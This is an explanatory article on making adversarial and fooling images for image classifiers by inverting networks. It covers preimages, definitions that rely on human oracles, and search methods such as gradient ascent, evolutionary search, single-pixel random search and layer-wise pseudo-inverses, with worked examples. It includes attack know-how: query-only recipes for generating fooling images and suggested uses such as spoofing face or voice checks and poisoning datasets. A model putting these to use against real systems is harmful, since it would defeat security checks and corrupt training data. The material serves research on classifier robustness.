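# Adversarial examples made by inverting a classifier, and how they compare with gradient-based attacks

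## Classifiers, input gradients and what it means to invert a network

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, and people can build inputs that these networks label wrongly with near certainty. One way is to alter a real photograph slightly until its label changes. Another is to choose a label first and search for any input that the network gives that label. This is called inverting the network, and the resulting images often look like television static to a person.

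Most inversion follows gradients, so the contrast writers tend to draw between "inversion" and "gradient-based attacks" is a bit misleading. The important differences are where the search starts, what constrains it and what the person running it wants.

### From pixels to probabilities

Take MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so the network's input x is a list of 784 numbers. These pass through a series of layers. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b, the biases. An activation function then bends each of the resulting numbers; without it, a stack of linear layers would amount to a single linear layer. Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*, write a network of this kind as

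y = softmax(φₙ(… φ₂(W₂ φ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂)))

where the φs are the activation functions. Just before the softmax there are ten scores, one per digit. These are the logits, and a logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z₁₀ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is the network's confidence. If the logit for "3" is 6 and the other nine logits are 0, the confidence is about 0.98.

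The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all ten logits leaves every probability unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. So even this last step has no unique inverse. Pattichis and colleagues can recover the logits from the probabilities only up to an added constant, and their formula picks the set of logits that sums to zero. The ten probabilities also add up to 1 for any picture, so confidence measures how the ten digits compare with one another, not whether the picture is a digit.

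### Two gradients from one calculation

Training a network means finding good weights. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described what became the standard procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, the difference between the network's output and the desired output. The adjustments rely on a gradient, which lists the rate at which the error changes as each weight increases. Back-propagation computes the gradient with the chain rule of calculus, working from the output layer back towards the input.

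Nothing forces the calculation to stop at the weights. Freeze them, carry the chain rule on to the pixels, and the result is the *input gradient*: one number per pixel, each the rate at which the error (or a logit, or a probability) changes as that pixel gets brighter. For the simplest possible score, the weighted sum w·x, the gradient with respect to the weights is x and the gradient with respect to the input is w. The training gradient depends on the example in hand, whereas the input gradient is a readout of what training has left in the weights. (In a deep network both depend on both, but the contrast is still a useful one to keep in mind.)

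An attacker needs the weights to compute an input gradient exactly, and may not have them. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*, a summary of the attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the usual terms. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, while a black-box attacker has only limited access. An attacker who can only submit images and read the output probabilities can still estimate the gradient by changing each pixel slightly, one at a time, and seeing how the probabilities change, but this takes 784 extra queries per step for an MNIST image.

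Two norms are commonly used to measure how much an image has changed. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. If one pixel changes by 0.5 and the rest stay the same, both norms equal 0.5. If all 784 pixels change by 0.1, the L-infinity norm is 0.1 but the L2 norm is 2.8. A limit on one norm therefore allows quite different images from a limit on the other.

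### Why a classifier has no unique inverse

Given any two of a network's input, weights and output, one can try to solve for the third. *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error* (Williams, 1986) sets this out in a small table, and *Inverse classification with logistic and softmax classifiers* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2023) describes the same three-way relationship. Solving for the output is prediction, solving for the weights is training, and solving for the input is inversion.

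A classifier gives one output for each image, but inverting it almost never gives a single image, because the output imposes fewer conditions than there are pixels. In MNIST, fixing the ten probabilities imposes only nine conditions on 784 pixels, since the tenth probability follows from the other nine. This count is exact for a softmax classifier with a single linear layer. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada point out in one of their proofs that the matrix that turns D pixels into differences between K logits has rank at most K − 1. The image can therefore move in at least D − K + 1 independent directions without changing any probability. For MNIST, that is 775 of 784 directions. Typically, 774 of them leave the logits themselves unchanged and make up the layer's *null space*, the directions in which a layer's input can change without changing its output. The remaining direction raises all ten logits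 equally, which doesn't change the softmax output.

In a deeper network, a first layer with more units than there are pixels may have no null space. But the whole network still maps 784 numbers to ten, and no continuous function that does so can be one-to-one. In *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999) call inversion an ill-posed problem because infinitely many inputs generally produce a given output, and no closed formula lists them.

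The *preimage* of an output, or of a range of outputs, is the full set of inputs that a network maps to it. The preimage is larger if one specifies only a label rather than exact probabilities, because the right logit then only has to be the largest. Describing such a set completely is infeasible for all but small networks. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) treats the exact computation as intractable. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) classify computing even provable bounds as #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. People who need guarantees instead use simpler shapes that either lie entirely inside the preimage or cover all of it.

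Inversion asks for much less: one member of the preimage, or a handful.

### An example small enough to do by hand

Consider a classifier with three inputs and two classes. It computes the score s = w·x with w = (1, −2, 2), so s = x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃. It then turns s into a probability for class A with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), which is the two-class softmax with the other logit held at zero. Suppose we want an input that the classifier assigns to class A with confidence 0.99.

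Setting 1/(1 + exp(−s)) = 0.99 gives exp(s) = 99, so s = ln 99 = 4.595. Every input that satisfies

x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃ = 4.595

will do. That equation describes a flat, endless plane in three-dimensional space, and the plane is the preimage of 0.99. The preimage of the label "class A" is bigger: it is the whole half of space where the score is positive.

We can take the point on the plane nearest to zero, which depends on the norm. In the L2 norm, it lies in the direction of w. Since w·w = 9, it is (4.595/9) × w, or about (0.511, −1.021, 1.021), at a distance of 1.532. In the L-infinity norm, it is (0.919, −0.919, 0.919), where all three inputs move by the same amount, with signs taken from w.

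The directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) both lie in the null space, because they contribute 2 − 2 = 0 and −2 + 2 = 0 to the score. Adding any multiple of either to an input therefore leaves the output unchanged. For example, adding 100 times (2, 1, 0) to the short solution gives (200.511, 98.979, 1.021). The classifier returns 0.99 for both inputs, so its output can't be used to tell them apart. Rossen's *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks* derives the same result for networks with a hidden layer. The pseudo-inverse, a standard matrix calculation, gives the one solution with no null-space part, and adding any null-space vector to it gives another equally valid input.

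The input gradient of this classifier's score is w everywhere, so each step of a gradient search moves the input forwards or backwards along w. A search that starts from (0, 0, 0) ends at the short solution, and one that starts from (2, 1, 0) ends at (2.511, −0.021, 1.021). The search doesn't change the part of the starting point that lies in the null space. This also holds exactly for the null space of the first layer in a deep network, because the chain rule multiplies by the first layer's weights last, so the gradient has no component in that layer's null space. If the search starts from static, some of the static may therefore stay in the picture because nothing in the gradient removes it.

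Pixels in real images have a limited range. If our three inputs had to lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible score would be 3, at (1, 0, 1), and the highest possible confidence about 0.953, so no permitted input would reach 0.99. *PREMAP* (2024) calls the part of a preimage that falls within an allowed region the restricted preimage, and here it is empty. This is much less likely with 784 pixels than with three inputs, but a mathematical solution can still have pixel values outside the allowed range, in which case it can't be displayed as an image.

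### Where inversion came from

Williams, who co-wrote the 1986 paper on the modern form of back-propagation, published a way to invert networks by gradient the same year. The method keeps the weights fixed, sends the error all the way back to the input units, and adjusts those instead. He tested it on a much simplified version of NETtalk, a network that converts text to speech, running it backwards to spell words from their sounds. The network saw three letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. Williams trained it on seven words (can, car, con, wan, war, was, won). To invert it, he set every letter unit to the same small value and presented the sounds of a word one by one. For each sound he typically ran 50 rounds of adjustment, read off the strongest letter in each position, then shifted all the values one place to the left and started the next search from there.

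For "was", the strongest letters after the second sound spelled "wos", which isn't one of the seven words. The vowel was still ambiguous at that point. After the final consonant arrived, *a* became the strongest vowel, as the correct vowel did in every such trial. The earlier sounds could influence the result only through the starting point, so the dependence on the starting point was useful in this experiment. Williams said that the problem is underdetermined, and suggested looking for solutions that fit several targets at once or that lie nearest to a given start. He also acknowledged that the network was tiny.

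According to Lu and colleagues, Linden and Kindermann (1989) arrived at the method independently in *Inversion of multilayer nets*. They searched for the input that minimises the squared difference between the network's output and a target, and reported that the answer is not unique and depends on where the search begins. Their longer treatment, *Inversion of neural networks by gradient descent*, appeared in a journal in 1990, and Kindermann and Linden (1992) published it again in a book on control applications. By the middle of the decade, a neural-network simulator offered the method as a menu item. The simulator's manual (University of Stuttgart, *The Algorithm*, 1995) lists the steps: feed in a uniform pattern, compute the output, send the error back to the input layer without changing any weights, move the input a small step against the gradient, and repeat until the output is close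 enough to the target.

Inversion was mostly used for purposes other than attacks. Linden and Kindermann proposed it as a tool for examining networks, detecting the features they rely on, testing their reliability, and constraint satisfaction, where some parts of a pattern are known and the network has to supply the rest. Engineers used it for control. If a network predicts what a machine will do after a given action, inverting the network finds an action that brings the machine close to a desired state. *Re: Network Inversion*, a short history that Linden posted to a Usenet newsgroup in 1992, mentions target tracking and balancing a pole on a cart. *Inversion of feedforward neural networks* (Jensen, Reed and colleagues, 1999) adds sonar analysis and the security of power grids as applications.

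One use of inversion in Linden's history resembles the later literature on attacks. He wrote that inversion easily generates counterexamples very close to the boundary between two classes. A person can label these correctly and add them to the training set, which moves the boundary. Lu and colleagues objected that plain gradient inversion returns more or less random members of the preimage. They preferred to ask for a specified one, such as the input nearest to a chosen reference point. This formulation is even closer to an attack. If the reference point is a photograph and the target is a wrong label, it is nearly the problem that an attacker solves when altering a real image.

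Security researchers also use the term *model inversion attack*, but for an attack that aims to reveal private training data, such as the face of a person whose photographs were used to train a face-recognition system. Such an attack may use the same gradients, but it succeeds only if the reconstruction resembles the real data, whereas inversion in Williams's sense only requires the network to give the chosen output. In the three-input classifier, (0.511, −1.021, 1.021) and (200.511, 98.979, 1.021) both score 0.99, so an attacker can't tell from the score alone which of them, if either, resembles anything in the training set.

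## What makes an input adversarial

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, broadly define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. An input that a network labels "7" doesn't qualify if it is a good picture of a 7, because the network is right. Judging whether the network is wrong requires a correct answer, which comes from what researchers call the oracle, in practice a person or a panel of people. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, let the oracle choose one of the classes or a "garbage class" for pictures that people can't label.

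In what follows, c(x) is the class the classifier chooses and o(x) is the oracle's answer. If x is a real image that the classifier gets right and x* is what the attacker submits, we can distinguish four kinds of input.

| Kind | Starts from | Succeeds if | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed image | a real image x | x* is within the perturbation budget ε of x, and c(x*) ≠ c(x) | the label of x |
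| Fooling image | anything | o(x*) is the garbage class, and the classifier's confidence exceeds a chosen threshold | no class |
| Unrestricted adversarial example | anything | o(x*) is a real class, and c(x*) ≠ o(x*) | the class people see |
| Invariance-based example | a real image x | c(x*) = c(x), but o(x*) is a different real class | the new class people see |

### Who decides the correct answer

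Researchers score perturbed images automatically, without looking at them. They take the label of x from the dataset and assume that a change smaller than ε leaves it correct. This assumption can fail. Tramèr and colleagues turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. They also tested a network that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct label on 87% of the test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1). On images that people had edited by hand within that limit, its labels matched those of human labellers only 12% of the time. The guarantee still held, but the people now saw a different digit. This may be a particular problem for networks that resist perturbations well. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) argues, from a simplified setting, that perturbations of such networks use features that are truly associated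 with the true class.

The hand-edited digits belong to the fourth kind. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines an invariance-based example as an input x* that lies in the same preimage as x but that the oracle puts in a different class. Making one is therefore a form of inversion in which an existing image supplies the target output. Using a network trained on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Jacobsen and colleagues produced pictures of quite different things to which the network assigned exactly the same 1,000 probabilities.

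People have to judge these attempts, and Tramèr and colleagues counted one as successful if more than 70% of their labellers agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by at most 0.4, their automated method succeeded on 37% of attempts and manual editing on 88%. They limited the distance because the attack is trivial without a limit. To attack an 8, one could submit any other digit that the classifier misreads as an 8. Jacobsen and colleagues set no limit, and point out that a single picture can then count as either kind of adversarial example. Suppose people read a picture as a 3 and the network labels it 8. Compared with a real 3, only the network's label has changed, while compared with a real 8, only the true class has changed.

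An unrestricted adversarial example may have no original image to take its label from. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), Song, Kushman and colleagues generated images from scratch and used the majority vote of five crowd workers as the correct label for each one. Workers could press "N/A" if an image belonged to no class. To check the procedure, they also tested it on ordinary MNIST digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels. Their definition covers only images that look realistic. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) extends it to any image with a recognisable class, even if the image looks unrealistic.

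*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers try to fool a classifier that tells birds from bicycles. At least three people judge each submission, and a single doubtful judge is enough to disqualify it. The classifier may abstain, so the attacker wins only if every judge is certain of one class and the classifier labels the submission as the other.

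The term has since also acquired a narrower meaning. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) requires an original image, which excludes anything made from scratch. It also requires people to rate the altered version as about as unmodified as real images from the same source. In tests with 346 participants, none of six published attacks produced images that met the standard for going unnoticed.

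A person must also judge whether an input is a fooling image, but this judgment is easier. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use the older name, rubbish-class examples, for inputs that a person would place in none of the training categories. They printed their own examples so that readers could check that none belonged to a category. They want a softmax classifier to assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes for such an input, and they count any probability above 0.5 as an error.

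### Hard cases

If an inversion search for "7" returns an image that a person also reads as a 7, the classifier and the oracle agree, so the image isn't adversarial, even though it was made artificially. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images towards high confidence and hoped to get recognisable ones. Most weren't, but a few did resemble their target class, including a bagel, a strawberry and a computer keyboard.

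The standard fooling image is pure noise that a network labels "lion" with 99.99% confidence. It isn't an unrestricted adversarial example, because Song's workers would press "N/A" and Brown's judges would reject it. It does meet Tramèr and colleagues' broadest definition, which covers any input created so that the classifier and the oracle disagree. But their classifier has no garbage output, so it disagrees with the oracle on every picture that can't be labeled, even when it gives each digit a probability of 10%. The definition of a fooling image therefore has to mention confidence.

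If a network labels noise "lion" with 30% confidence, that is not an error under Goodfellow's threshold of 0.5. But if noise should get nearly equal probabilities across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, "lion" should get about 0.1%, so 30% is about 300 times too high. Nguyen and colleagues treated scores in this range as failures of their search. When they evolved static for all 1,000 classes, the median confidence was only 21.59%, although 45 classes reached 99% or more. A fixed threshold of 0.5 also can't suit every classifier. With two classes, the larger probability is always at least 0.5, so practically any noise would count as an error. It makes more sense to set the threshold according to what the surrounding system does at a given confidence.

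One of the images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, but no ball. They say that a person who hadn't seen the label wouldn't call it a baseball, though someone who has can see where the label comes from. It is a fooling image if the judge is asked "What is this?", but "baseball" might well be the right answer to "Which of these 1,000 things is it most like?" It isn't an unrestricted adversarial example in either case, because nobody sees a class other than baseball in it.

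The last case is an inverted image that matches a training image. If the training label was right, the classifier is also right and the image is not adversarial, though it is the best possible result for someone running a model inversion attack. If the label was wrong and the network memorised it, the image is an unrestricted adversarial example, because people see one class and the network predicts another.

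### Whether a fooling image is an error

The word "fooling" implies that the network has made a mistake. The argument is that confidence in "lion" should reflect whether the picture shows a lion. Static shows neither a lion nor any of the network's other classes, so 99.99% confidence in "lion" is wrong.

One can reject the first premise. Every training image belonged to some class, so training only rewarded the network for telling the classes apart. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results. Such a network models p(y|X), the probability of a label given an image, but does not estimate p(X), the probability of the image itself. On this reading, a 99.99% score for "lion" means that the image is almost certainly a lion if it belongs to one of the thousand classes, and static doesn't meet that condition. Some formal accounts of robustness also exclude such images.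 Tramèr and colleagues require a robust classifier to agree with the oracle only on inputs that the oracle assigns to a class, and a fooling image is an invalid entry in the contest that Brown and colleagues proposed.

Goodfellow's preferred output, an even spread of probability across the classes, is a partial reply. A classifier that must choose among fixed classes can still produce that output, so the forced choice accounts for the label "lion" but not obviously for the 99.99% probability. I don't think this settles the question, however.

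If static has practically no chance of arising from any of the classes, the odds that it is a lion rather than a bagel depend on the ratio of two tiny numbers, and probability theory doesn't require that ratio to be one. Equal class probabilities are a sensible design goal, and Goodfellow and colleagues present them as a preference.

The stronger reply is that engineers build systems that act on a classifier's confidence. Brown and colleagues describe a home assistant that thinks it has heard its owner ask to text a sensitive message to someone. The assistant can ask the owner to confirm the recipient if its confidence is low, but if it is confident and wrong, it sends the message to a stranger. Nobody can guarantee that the microphone will pick up only clear requests. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, address the same habit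 of assuming that high confidence means the input resembles the training data.

Reading 99.99% as a conditional probability is therefore fine when someone guarantees the condition, as a benchmark's curators do. Nobody guarantees it for a camera at a door, where a fooling image causes a real error in the system as a whole, whether one blames the network or the engineers who read too much into its softmax output.

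### Who gains from each kind

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by the inputs they can submit. The most constrained attacker receives an image and may change it only in ways that no person can detect. Some attackers may change the image visibly as long as its content stays the same, others may submit anything that looks unsuspicious, and others may submit anything that carries a required payload. The least constrained attacker may submit any input.

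Someone evading a detector usually has content to deliver. A pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match must keep the fight watchable, but viewers will tolerate cropping or a thick border. A spammer can compose an image from scratch as long as the advertisement stays readable. Unrestricted adversarial examples fit these cases well, but fooling images don't, because people can't read any content in them. An attacker could also use an invariance-based example, changing a permitted picture until people see something prohibited while the filter's label stays the same.

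Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of an attacker who needs the change to an image to be undetectable. In the usual example, a vandal subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it, but the vandal could knock the sign over instead. They also note that an attacker can submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong, and that many defences against small perturbations make this easier by lowering accuracy on unaltered images.

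Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagrees with part of this in a subsection under his own name. The main text suggests that a classifier with errors over a larger volume of inputs should be easier to attack. He replies that volume is mostly irrelevant to security, and that it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. He also defends research on small perturbations as basic science in a footnote. In later work, Fazlija and colleagues still treat invisibility as a core property of adversarial images, and the six attacks they tested don't meet that standard.

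Fooling images suit an attacker who wants a false match and doesn't need to fool a person. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that checks its owner's face. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that noise might replace a face, a fingerprint or a voice at a security check, and that bystanders might not realise an attack was happening. An attack seems more likely to go unnoticed with sound than with faces. Gilmer and colleagues cite earlier work on voice commands that devices obey but people can't understand, and a short burst of noise may not attract attention. A guard would probably notice someone holding up a sheet of static. Gilmer and colleagues expect an attacker at a guarded gate to prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which also fools the guard.

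Fooling images could also be used to pollute datasets, though this use is more speculative. If a company collects images from the web and keeps those that an existing classifier labels with high confidence, a fooling image could pass the filter and enter the next training set labeled "lion". The attacker doesn't need any particular person to see the image, but does need it to go unchecked.

The owners of a classifier may have the clearest use for fooling images. They have the weights, and they don't have to get an image past a guard or print it. Suhail and Sethi trained a generator to produce fooling images, which they call counterfeits, for classifiers of digits, clothing and small photographs. The classifiers labelled the displayed examples with near-perfect confidence, although the images looked distinctly unlike the training data. If an owner planned to let the system act on any prediction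 with confidence above, say, 99%, a handful of such images would be enough to show that the threshold won't keep out unfamiliar inputs.

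## Searching for an input that a classifier gives a chosen label

The most direct way to make a fooling image is to freeze the network's weights and search for one input at a time. Some search methods need access to the weights, while others need only the output probabilities. With most of them, a failed search doesn't show whether a solution exists.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent on a class works like Williams's 1986 method, except that it raises the score for a class k instead of matching a target output. After each step it clips pixel values to the permitted range, and it stops when the confidence passes a threshold. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network.

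The "score" can be the logit zₖ, the probability pₖ or its logarithm, and the choice matters. The chain rule gives

∇ ln pₖ = ∇zₖ − Σᵢ pᵢ ∇zᵢ  and  ∇pₖ = pₖ ∇ ln pₖ.

A search that maximizes the target class's logit may also raise the logits of other classes. Maximizing the log-probability also pushes the other logits down, each in proportion to its class's current probability. The gradient of the target class's probability, pₖ, points in the same direction as the gradient of the log-probability but is pₖ times as long, so if the starting image has a probability of 0.001, the first steps are a thousand times shorter than they would be with the log-probability.

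Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada ran into a similar problem when they looked for an input close to a given image x̄. If the search trades distance against pₖ, it seems to get stuck at a useless solution very near x̄, even with a linear classifier and two classes. They therefore minimise

(λ/2)‖x − x̄‖² − ln pₖ(x)

where λ sets how much distance matters. For a softmax classifier with a single linear layer, this has exactly one minimum. Newton's method, which uses second derivatives as well as the gradient, reaches it from any starting point if the step lengths are chosen properly. Each step requires solving a system with one equation per class rather than one per pixel, and a full search takes between a few milliseconds and about a second. Deep networks lose the guarantee of a single minimum.

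Nguyen and colleagues tried gradient ascent on AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on ImageNet. They started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little random noise, and followed the gradient of one class's softmax probability until that probability reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman had used the same technique in 2013, but to picture what a network associates with each class. They added an image prior, a penalty on the sum of squared pixel values, and got pictures with recognisable parts such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles. They didn't report the network's confidence in these pictures, so Nguyen and colleagues repeated the work with some changes. In one version they multiplied the image (with the ImageNet average subtracted) by 0.99 at every step, so any pixel value that the gradient doesn't replenish halves in about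 69 steps. This removes the null-space noise that plain gradient ascent leaves behind.

With this prior the average confidence was 98.59%, and the images were easier to recognise. Nguyen and colleagues also tried blurring the image slightly after every step and setting the faintest fifth of the pixels to zero. With stronger blurring and smaller steps, some images became clearer, but many classes never reached 99%. A prior of this kind therefore lowers confidence somewhat, as expected when the search has two aims, and it doesn't guarantee a recognisable image.

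### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm needs only the network's output probabilities, not its gradients or weights. It changes images at random and keeps the changes that raise the probability of the chosen label. Nguyen and colleagues used a variant called MAP-Elites, which stores the best image found so far for every class. Each round mutates a stored image and runs the result through the network. The new image replaces the stored image for any class in which it scores higher, so a mutated version of an image with a low score for "lizard" can become the best image found for "bagel".

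The experiments used two ways of describing an image. In the direct encoding, every pixel has its own numbers, which start random and mutate independently. In the other, a small "pattern-producing network" takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, and evolution alters the network instead of the pixels. The network's units compute functions such as sines and Gaussians, so the pictures tend to have symmetry and repetition. People had already used such networks to breed recognisable pictures by hand, so the encoding could produce them.

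On MNIST, the direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to produce, for every digit, an unrecognisable image that the classifier labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The pattern-producing networks reached the same confidence after a few generations. Their images for "1" tended to have vertical bars, and those for "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half, but people couldn't read them as digits.

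High confidence was harder to reach on ImageNet. The direct encoding reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, while pattern-producing networks reached 88.11% after 5,000. AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on all real photographs and 86.7% on those it labelled correctly, so the typical patterned image scored about as high as a correctly labelled photograph.

The exceptions were the many ImageNet classes for cats and dogs, where scores were low. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network was harder to fool on these classes because it had seen more cats and dogs in training. They also suggest that evolution had difficulty raising the score for "Japanese spaniel" without also raising the score for "Blenheim spaniel", which limits both because softmax scores must sum to one. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

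They also made the task harder by averaging the confidence of three networks with different architectures. After 4,000 generations, evolution had still found images that scored at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median was 65.2%. (Some images evolved against a single network also fooled others that had played no part in the search.)

The 21.59% figure for raw static is low mostly because the search stopped early. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated both experiments on AlexNet and obtained similar medians with the original settings, which gave the direct encoding about 8,000 queries per class. A query means showing the network one image. With a larger population and 50,000 queries per class, the direct encoding's median rose to 99.91%.

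Gupta and colleagues then tried a simpler search that starts from a black image. At each step, it picks one colour channel of one pixel at random, gives it a random value, and keeps the change only if the probability of the target label goes up. It stops after 50,000 queries. They compared the methods on AlexNet, on ResNet-50 (a later convolutional network), and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another.

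| Median confidence in the target class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned images, 2,000 queries per class | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| Patterned images, 50,000 queries | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Direct encoding, 8,000 queries | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct encoding, 50,000 queries | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| One pixel at a time, 50,000 queries | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

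The single-pixel search changed a median of between 1.25% and 3.62% of the pixels, so most of each image stayed black. Its mean confidence was 75.42% on AlexNet and 79.53% on ResNet-50, because it failed on a fair number of classes, which the medians don't show. On ViT-B/16 the mean was 99.41%, and the median had reached 95% after 13,700 queries. The search did best when it started from a black image and worst when it started from random pixels.

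Random search is inefficient. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image has about 150,000 values. One input gradient gives a direction for changing all of them, while one query in the single-pixel search shows only whether a single change helped. An attacker without the weights may have to accept this inefficiency. Gupta and colleagues needed between 0.2 and 1.65 hours on a modern graphics processor to attack all 1,000 classes, so the time required isn't much of an obstacle if the classifier's owner doesn't limit queries.

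### Root-finding

Gradient ascent changes the input to raise one class's score as far as possible. Root-finding searches for an input that produces a specific output, such as 0.91 for "3" and 0.01 for each of the other digits. It adjusts the input to bring the difference r between the actual and desired outputs toward zero, using the Jacobian J, a table of the rates at which each output changes with each pixel. For MNIST, J has ten rows and 784 columns.

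Pattichis and colleagues use a standard root-finder, the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm. In its textbook form, each step δ solves

(JᵀJ + μI) δ = −Jᵀr

where I is the identity matrix and μ is a damping number that the algorithm adjusts as it goes. When μ is large, the step is a short one down the gradient of the squared error. When μ is small, the step jumps to where the error would vanish if the network were linear. The equation can be rearranged so that there is one unknown per class instead of one per pixel. The main cost is then the Jacobian, which takes about one backward pass per class: ten for MNIST but a thousand for ImageNet.

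They ran it on two vision transformers, ViT-tiny and DINOv3-Base, after fine-tuning them on MNIST to 95.7% and 99.8% accuracy. Each search started from a random image and ran for up to 30 iterations. The images they display look random, but the networks give each one a probability of at least 0.9 for the target digit and at most 0.1 for any other. They describe these scores as near perfect, although 0.9 is a much weaker standard than the 99.99% that Nguyen and colleagues reached on the same digits. The method is guaranteed to converge only when it starts close to a solution, and they don't report how often searches from random images failed.

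The inputs may look random partly because the search started from noise. Every Levenberg–Marquardt step is a combination of the rows of J, so, like a gradient step, it can't remove starting noise in the first layer's null space. Starting the search from a blank image would better test how much of the noise is due to the network itself.

### Inverting one layer at a time

Pattichis and colleagues also invert networks from the output backwards, without any search, as Rossen did in 1990. Their algorithm works on networks built from linear layers, a softmax and activation functions that have an inverse. For each desired output, it goes through these steps:

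1. It turns the desired probabilities y into logits with zᵢ = ln yᵢ − (the average of ln yⱼ over all classes). For the target of 0.91 and nine times 0.01, this gives 4.06 for the chosen digit and −0.45 for each of the others.
2. It undoes the activation function. One suitable function is the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a small slope, so the inverse divides negative numbers by that slope. The ordinary ReLU turns every negative number into zero, and nothing can recover what was there.
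3. It subtracts the biases and multiplies by the pseudo-inverse of the weight matrix.
4. It adds a random vector from the layer's null space, then moves back to the previous layer.
5. When it reaches the pixels, it runs the network forwards to check the output, and returns an error if the probabilities are wrong.

The third step can be unstable. A weight matrix stretches some directions more than others, by factors called its singular values, and the pseudo-inverse reverses this stretching. If the layer shrinks a direction a thousandfold, the pseudo-inverse enlarges it a thousandfold, along with any rounding error in it. The ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest nonzero one is the condition number. If it is too large, the algorithm discards the smallest singular values until the ratio falls below a cap such as 100. This makes the calculation stable but the inverse only approximate.

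The method requires a computationally intensive matrix calculation only once per layer, and each new image after that takes only a few multiplications. It doesn't apply directly to the attention layers of a transformer, so Pattichis and colleagues use root-finding for those instead.

A network with two layers shows how much depends on the choices made along the way. Let the first layer have the weights

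W₁ = [1 0 1; 0 1 −1]

with no biases, followed by a leaky ReLU of slope 0.1. The hidden values are then h₁, computed from x₁ + x₃, and h₂, computed from x₂ − x₃. Let the score be h₁ − h₂, and suppose again that we want a confidence of 0.99, which requires a score of 4.595.

The pseudo-inverse of the second layer splits the score evenly and gives h = (2.2975, −2.2975). Undoing the activation leaves the first number unchanged and multiplies the second by ten, so the first layer must produce (2.2975, −22.975). Its pseudo-inverse gives x ≈ (−6.13, −14.55, 8.42).

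Now add 2.2975 to both hidden values, which doesn't change their difference. This gives h = (4.595, 0), and the same procedure returns x ≈ (3.06, 1.53, 1.53). The classifier assigns exactly the same confidence to both inputs, but the first is almost five times as far from zero. Taking the smallest solution at each layer doesn't produce the smallest input, because the inverse activation magnifies negative numbers in between. (The smallest input of all is about (2.07, −0.21, 2.28), which neither choice finds.)

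Both answers fall outside the pixel range of 0 to 1, and adding null-space vectors can't bring them inside it. The highest score for any permitted input is 2.1, at (1, 0, 1), which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.89. Clipping the finished answers changes their scores. The first becomes (0, 0, 1), with a score of 1.1, and the second becomes (1, 1, 1), with a score of 2. A gradient search that clips at every step reaches the best permitted input, (1, 0, 1), because the gradient always raises x₁ and x₃ and lowers x₂. The algorithms that Pattichis and colleagues print don't enforce the pixel range, so anyone who wants images within that range has to add a step that does.

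### Can the method generate every possible input?

Pattichis and colleagues claim that the layer-by-layer algorithm generates all the images that produce a given set of probabilities. Any such image produces particular hidden values in the network, and the values going into each layer equal the pseudo-inverse solution plus some null-space vector. Working backwards could therefore reach any of these images, given exact arithmetic and access to every null-space vector and every set of suitable logits.

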